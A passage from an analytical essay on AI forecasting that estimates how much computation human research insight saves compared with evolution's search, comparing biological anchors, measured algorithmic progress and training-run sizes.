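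The laboratories now report that their models do a growing share of AI research. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) says its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI (September 2026), in *Research acceleration*, says it has built an "automated research intern" that can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security (September 2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reports that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. The companies measured all of this themselves, and Anthropic used its own models as raters. Leading work can also mean carrying out an idea from a person or a published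 paper, so these figures don't measure how much of the insight comes from the models.

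## How many orders of magnitude does human insight plausibly save?

The companies' figures measure how much work their models do, but not how many designs anyone's ideas have ruled out. Forecasters instead estimate how much computation a blind search would need and how much of it human insight could save. Their estimates of the saving range from none to 25 orders of magnitude.

### Five, ten or twenty-five

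Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, asked how fast a computer would have to be to rerun the evolution of nervous systems in one year. They assumed 10^19 insects with 10^5 neurons each, as in a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to include all other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons. The computer would have to simulate these neurons a billion times faster than real time to cover a billion years of evolution in one year.

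The largest uncertainty is how much computation it takes to simulate a neuron. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP for each simulated second. A model with realistic electrical behaviour takes 1.2 million, and a more detailed one takes up to 10,000 times more than that. Models that summarise whole groups of neurons might take 100 to 1,000 times less computation than the simple model. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the required computer would perform between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP per second.

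The top of that range follows from their inputs (10^25 × 10^9 × 10^10). The bottom doesn't seem to, since even a neuron that needs only 1 FLOP per second gives 10^34. Either the low figure is a slip, or it assumes neurons that need less computation than the ones they describe. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the published range is 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. The recalculated low end, 3 × 10^41, is close to Cotra's 10^41, although she counted worms and they counted insects.

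Shulman and Bostrom then list the ways natural selection is inefficient at producing intelligence. Much of selection acts on other traits, such as immune defenses against evolving parasites. Bigger brains use energy and take longer to mature, so a cleverer animal may leave fewer offspring. In a very dangerous environment, animals die before they can benefit from learning. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it makes no use of the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects. An engineer could avoid all this by selecting only for intelligence, using a smooth series of increasingly hard tests. A good test might also need far less computation than simulating an animal's whole life.

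Cotra's list is shorter. Besides the oversized populations and the noisy signal, she mentions that engineers could build artificial environments that test precisely for the behaviour they want.

Shulman and Bostrom write that the savings "could be 5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". They give this range to express ignorance, because they could find no basis for even a rough estimate. It covers only the savings from running an evolutionary search well, though people sometimes quote it as an estimate of what human ideas save in general. Nothing on the list requires knowing how a good learner works, so ideas such as convolution or temporal-difference learning would save something extra.

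How plausible the three numbers are also depends on the starting point. Taking 25 orders of magnitude off Cotra's 10^41 leaves 10^16 FLOP, which a single modern AI chip can perform in about ten seconds. That is a hundred million times less than Cotra's estimate for one person's brain from birth to adulthood, so hardly anyone who accepts her starting point could believe in a saving that large. Taking 25 orders off the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range leaves 3 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of the largest recent training runs. A saving of 25 orders is plausible only if the neurons that existed during evolution did a great deal of computation that an engineer can ignore.

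### The savings implied by Cotra's forecast

Cotra's forecast implies a range of figures for how much computation human ideas save, though she never gave a single figure. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, she describes the evolution anchor as the computation needed to search for a baby's learning algorithm and then run it. If somebody could write that algorithm down, only the computation for running it would be left, which is the 10^24 FLOP one brain uses while growing up. She calls this the lifetime anchor.

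Most of her other hypotheses start from a network of roughly brain size and ask how much training it needs. The answer depends mainly on the horizon, her term for how long the learner must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. A language model gets feedback after every word. A StarCraft program can play for ten minutes before it wins or loses, and an animal lives for years before it has offspring or fails to. Her estimates run from about 10^31 FLOP when feedback comes quickly to about 10^38 when each attempt takes very long. On these estimates, fast feedback saves up to seven orders of magnitude.

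Hobbhahn, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, gave the same hypotheses different weights:

| Hypothesis | FLOP needed | Orders of magnitude below 10^41 | Cotra's weight (2020) | Hobbhahn's best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10^24 | 17 | 5% | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | about 10^31 | 10 | 20% | 24% |
| Recipe the size of the genome | about 3 × 10^33 | 7.5 | 10% | 1% |
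| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | in between | between 3 and 10 | 30% | 35% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | about 10^38 | 3 | 15% | 17% |
| All of evolution | 10^41 | 0 | 10% | 3% |

The remaining 10% in each column covers the case where none of these amounts is enough. The median in both columns falls in the medium-horizon row, so each forecaster's implied saving is most likely between three and ten orders of magnitude. This is a rough reading, because each hypothesis has its own wide distribution, and Cotra calls the choice of weights the most subjective part of the exercise. She says nearly all the criticism she received was about the weights.

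The genome row comes closest to isolating the value of a better search method. Its target is about as big as what natural selection found, a recipe with as many numbers as the genome has bytes, but the search is as efficient as ordinary machine learning, which would save about 7.5 orders of magnitude. Neither forecaster trusts the figure much. Cotra gave it a lower weight because researchers had rarely trained one system to generate another, and the attempts she looked at had not worked well. Hobbhahn doesn't believe that a byte of genome corresponds to a number in a neural network.

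He lowered the weight on the evolution anchor because he thinks that gradient descent is much more efficient than evolutionary algorithms, and that machine learning systems can include so much human knowledge that they skip large parts of evolution. His overall weight, which allows for things the model leaves out, is 5%. These percentages are his probabilities that engineers would need about as much computation as evolution used, not estimates of how much computation human insight saves.

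Cotra also allows that human designs may be worse than nature's. A camera has far fewer pixels than an eye, is bulkier, and takes more energy to make. Solar panels convert sunlight better than leaves do but cost much more to manufacture. Engineers have worked on cameras for about a century, whereas eyes evolved over a vastly longer period. She therefore assumes that a machine with the abilities she has in mind, if built in 2020, would have needed ten times the brain's computing rate. Human ideas may greatly shorten the search and still produce a machine that needs more computation than the brain.

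Hobbhahn disagrees with her here too, because he thinks people learn under handicaps that machines don't share, such as limited data, limited energy and no way to learn from many lives at once. His best guess is that a machine would need about a third of the brain's rate, which makes his saving about one and a half orders of magnitude larger than hers for any given horizon.

### Has anyone specified the right search space?

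All of these estimates assume that the search will eventually succeed. In *A review of the bio anchors report* (2022), Jennifer Lin argues that nobody knows how to specify a set of designs that a program could search efficiently and that includes one capable of general intelligence. Without such a set, the amount of computation evolution used doesn't put an upper limit on how much our search would need.

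Her argument depends on how different brains are from the networks of 2020. As Ahuja and Schmidt summarise it, she thinks evolution chose from a much larger range of designs. Brains have more tangled connections, with signals running backwards as well as forwards. Their state changes from moment to moment by more complicated rules, and their wiring changes during an animal's life, whereas engineers usually fix a network's layout before training. She suggests that one could in principle work out the size of a space that includes all these features and then calculate how much computation it would take to search it, but neither she nor Ahuja and Schmidt could give a figure.

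A search cannot find a design that its search space leaves out, as AutoML-Zero could not find convolution. If every design that engineers consider lacks something essential that brains have, the engineers' ideas have saved nothing, because they have narrowed the search to a region without a solution. A wider space would include the solution, but the solution may then be too rare to find.

The dispute depends on probabilities that nobody can derive from data. According to a commenter on Lin's review, she thinks it about 50% likely that the brain has some such special ingredient, and Cotra thinks it about 10% likely. He considers even 5% generous, given the history of AI progress and what researchers know about the brain. Progress since 2022 somewhat supports his view, because much the same family of networks has kept improving with more compute. But that is evidence that the space contains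 very good designs, and Lin was worried about the final improvements needed.

Lin's objection also suggests treating the evolution anchor as a soft upper limit on the compute needed. Karnofsky's *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* interprets the whole method as a way to set bounds. A soft upper limit is still useful when the estimates below it are so uncertain, but it holds only if the space people search is at least as good as the one evolution searched.

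### The measured savings

Researchers have directly measured how much less compute a task needs as methods improve. These measurements underestimate what human ideas have saved, because they start from systems that people had already designed.

The 44-fold saving Cotra relied on comes from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), in which Hernandez and Brown retrained image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 until each was as accurate as AlexNet, the 2012 network that made convolutional networks famous. The compute needed halved about every 16 months, partly because later networks needed fewer passes through the data and partly because they needed less computation per image. The saving would have been 30-fold if AlexNet had trained for only 62 passes. Either way, seven years of ideas saved about one and a half orders of magnitude.

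Language models improved faster. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, covers more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. The compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, though the data are consistent with anything from 5 to 14 months. At about that rate, the compute needed falls roughly 22,000-fold over ten years, or 4.3 orders of magnitude.

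Gundlach and colleagues tried to rebuild that total from individual ideas, which they tested themselves. At 2023's typical compute, replacing LSTMs with Transformers reduced the amount needed about 350-fold. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text saved another 3.7-fold, and all the refinements that help equally at every scale together saved 2.6-fold. These savings multiply to about 3,360-fold, or 3.5 orders of magnitude. The Transformer accounts for 72% of that on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP the same ideas might save only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that ten years of Moore's law would bring.

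A decade of work on language models saved about four orders of magnitude, and most of that came from one design. Hernandez and Brown report that the time needed to solve a standard set of mathematical planning problems on unchanged hardware halved every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. That is nearly six orders of magnitude in 21 years, in a field that could not draw on ideas from the brain.

More recent estimates conflict:

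| Estimate | What improves | Gain per year | Orders of magnitude if it lasted ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Training, with data and model size fixed | 1.6 times | 2 |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute to reach a fixed score | 2.8 times | 4.5 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running a model of a given ability | about 3 times | 4.8 |
| MIRI | Training compute to match an earlier leading model | 16 to 60 times | 12 to 18 |

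*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) points out that several popular figures closely agree: Ho and colleagues' halving time of eight months, a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the threefold gain in *The Price of Progress* (2025). But the agreement is partly a coincidence, because the threefold gain describes the cost of using a finished model, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, rather than the compute needed to train one.

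The lowest rate comes from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, which held the data and model size fixed. The difference between 1.6-fold and threefold a year therefore probably includes better data and better-chosen sizes. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress might come from better data quality, so "algorithmic progress" may be the wrong name for it. Choosing better training text is also a human contribution, but a different kind from inventing attention.

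Hobbhahn thought the usual figures left out an important kind of progress, software that makes better use of chips. Gundlach found that the savings in operations closely matched the savings in running time, and that the gains from such software and similar improvements looked fairly small in comparison.

The highest rate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which estimates how quickly the compute needed to reach each level of ability falls once some model has reached it. A commenter on the LessWrong version replies that two or three models account for most of the result. Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, for instance, are widely thought to have used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model looks far more efficient by comparison.

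Even if 60-fold is right for the year or so after a record, it is a poor basis for a ten-year estimate. Over a decade, that rate would imply a saving of 18 orders of magnitude, more than the gap between the computation in evolution's search and in one person's lifetime of learning. A wasteful first attempt leaves a lot to save, but most of those savings are made early.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) similarly separates the efficiency frontier from the ability frontier, and compares models that reach the same level with less compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that scale strongly affects the rate, but the paper's data included too few starting models of widely different sizes to show how.

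If I extend the two ten-year totals from 2023 to 2026, using 1.6-fold a year for the lower and threefold for the higher, the saving since 2012 comes to between four and six orders of magnitude. This leaves out everything people had worked out by 2012, which a blind search would also have had to find. AlexNet already had local windows, shared weights and backpropagation, and the LSTM already had gates and learned by gradient descent.

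### From evolution to the largest training run

A high estimate comes from comparing evolution's 10^41 FLOP with the compute engineers have used. In September 2025 the largest published estimate for a single training run was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a little over 14 orders of magnitude less. Newer runs are probably larger. If compute kept growing at the 3.6-fold a year that Astral Codex Ten reports from Epoch AI's data, the largest run in autumn 2026 would use about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, and the gap would still be nearly 14 orders of magnitude.

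Much of this gap comes from sources other than insight, and the largest may be human writing. The largest language models train on about 10^13 words. If people write 1,000 words an hour and a brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, the writers' brains used about 4 × 10^28 FLOP to write them, roughly 70 times as much as the training run. This figure leaves out most of the text's value, because the writers had evolved brains and had inherited what earlier generations learned. A model that learns to predict their text gets some of the results of evolution's search without repeating it, whereas a rerun of evolution would start without any human writing.

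Nobody knows how much compute a system would need without human-written text to learn from. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, but no one has trained a general system that way.

Deliberate selection accounts for another part of the gap. A laboratory that keeps the model with the best scores on reasoning tests follows Shulman and Bostrom's recommendation, and it only needs to know what to reward. Whether to call this human insight is a matter of definition. I would count it as a human saving but not as a design insight, because it doesn't rule out any designs in advance.

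The comparison also assumes that today's systems have reached the target. Evolution produced a learner that can become competent in almost any human occupation after about 10^24 FLOP of experience, whereas training produces a system that already has its skills. Cotra notes that the models she knew of always took longer than people to learn a task. If matching people's ability to learn takes 10^30 FLOP with present methods, the gap shrinks to 11 orders of magnitude, or to six if it takes 10^35 FLOP. If present methods can't match it with any amount of compute, as Lin fears, the comparison fails.

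Uncertainty in the anchor can raise or lower the figure. Correcting for Earth's good luck could add as many as six orders of magnitude, but that luck would have helped evolution, and engineers would still have to explain why they didn't need it.

Counting only the final training run clearly overstates the savings from human insight. Evolution's 10^41 FLOP includes every failed animal, so a fair comparison must include every failed experiment and, arguably, the thinking behind it. Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending, according to a March 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

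### What did the thinking cost?

People's ideas came from brains, and brains compute. Suppose that 100,000 researchers worked on AI for 30 years, at 2,000 hours a year, and that a brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second. A working year has 7.2 × 10^6 seconds, so:

10^5 people × 30 years × 7.2 × 10^6 seconds × 10^15 FLOP per second ≈ 2 × 10^28 FLOP

That is about 40 times the largest published training run, and about 13 orders of magnitude less than evolution.

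Every input is an assumption. The assumed number of people is probably too high, since the field was small for most of the period, and 10,000 researchers over ten years would use only 7 × 10^26 FLOP. Counting every hour of the 30 years, because people also think outside working hours, gives 10^29 FLOP. Counting each researcher's upbringing also gives 10^29, since a brain uses about 10^24 FLOP to reach adulthood.

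The most doubtful input is the brain's computation rate, 10^15 FLOP per second. Cotra bases it on about 10^15 synapses that each fire roughly once a second, with one to ten FLOP per firing, and says it could be wrong by a couple of orders of magnitude. But the estimate for a worm rests on the same kind of assumption. If a synapse does 100 times more computation than assumed, the estimates for the researchers' thinking and evolution's search both grow 100 times larger, and their ratio stays the same. The comparison with chips would change, because the FLOP in a training run are counted directly.

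Experiments also use compute. If ten companies each used ten times as much compute for research as the largest published run used, that would add 5 × 10^28 FLOP. Thinking and experiments together would then total about 7 × 10^28 FLOP, about 12 orders of magnitude below 10^41. I chose those numbers to be generous, and they still reduce the high estimate by only two orders of magnitude.

Researchers rely on mathematics, writing and physics that other people invented, but counting all human thought would not close the gap either. About 10^11 people have ever lived. If each performed 10^24 FLOP, their thinking would total 10^35 FLOP, a million times less than evolution's search. This is the strongest reason I can find for believing that intelligent search needs much less computation than blind search. But the comparison has a large caveat, because all of those people started with brains that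 evolution had found.

Whether to include the researchers' thinking depends on the question. Someone estimating how many chips a company must buy can leave it out, since their brains don't run on chips. It matters more to someone who expects AI systems to do the research, because then the thinking also has to happen on chips, perhaps less efficiently than in a brain.

It is also hard to separate the contribution of thinking from that of experiments. Ahuja and Schmidt record an argument by Shulman and another commenter that progress in AI software has depended mostly on available compute, and that people find the best algorithms for a given amount of compute fairly soon after they get it. If that is right, many insights come when researchers finally have enough compute to run the experiments that suggest them. Attention fits this only partly, because Bahdanau and his colleagues needed enough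 compute to train a translation program but also had a reason to expect the idea to work.

The measured savings since 2012 are therefore about four to six orders of magnitude, and the whole gap from evolution is about 12, after subtracting the computation used for thought and experiments. Human design insight in the narrow sense probably saved an amount between these figures. I would put it nearer the middle than either end, because the lower figure leaves out the most basic ideas and the higher one includes the effect of human text. The forecasters' weights give a similar range using a different method, though both estimates depend on Cotra's figure of 10^41.

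### The rate mattered more than the anchor

The size of the total saving turned out to matter less for forecasting than how quickly people add to it. In his 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander traces most of the error in Cotra's forecast to her figure for algorithmic progress, which was 30% a year instead of about 200%. She had warned that she had spent the least time on that part of her model.

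Alexander uses John Crox's comparison of forecasts by Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra and Davidson expected the effective compute in a training run to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Alexander puts the distance to human-level AI in 2020 at about twelve orders of magnitude, which takes about 22 years to cover at the expected rate and 12 at the actual one. Correcting only the algorithmic part of the expected rate shortens the 22 years to 13, so the errors in spending, chip prices and the length of training runs account for very little of the difference. When Crox put the new numbers into Davidson's model, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

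Alexander says later research showed that measured progress can differ by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet, the basis of Cotra's rate, was an easy one. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that anyone who measures a new idea at small scale is likely to underestimate it in this way. Cotra lowered the figure further, which made the error larger.

The anchors hardly affected the result. Alexander finds that the highest and lowest cancel out, and that a forecast using only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same date. An error in an anchor stays the same size over time, while an error in a growth rate compounds. After ten years, progress of 30% a year saves one order of magnitude, and progress of 200% a year saves almost five.
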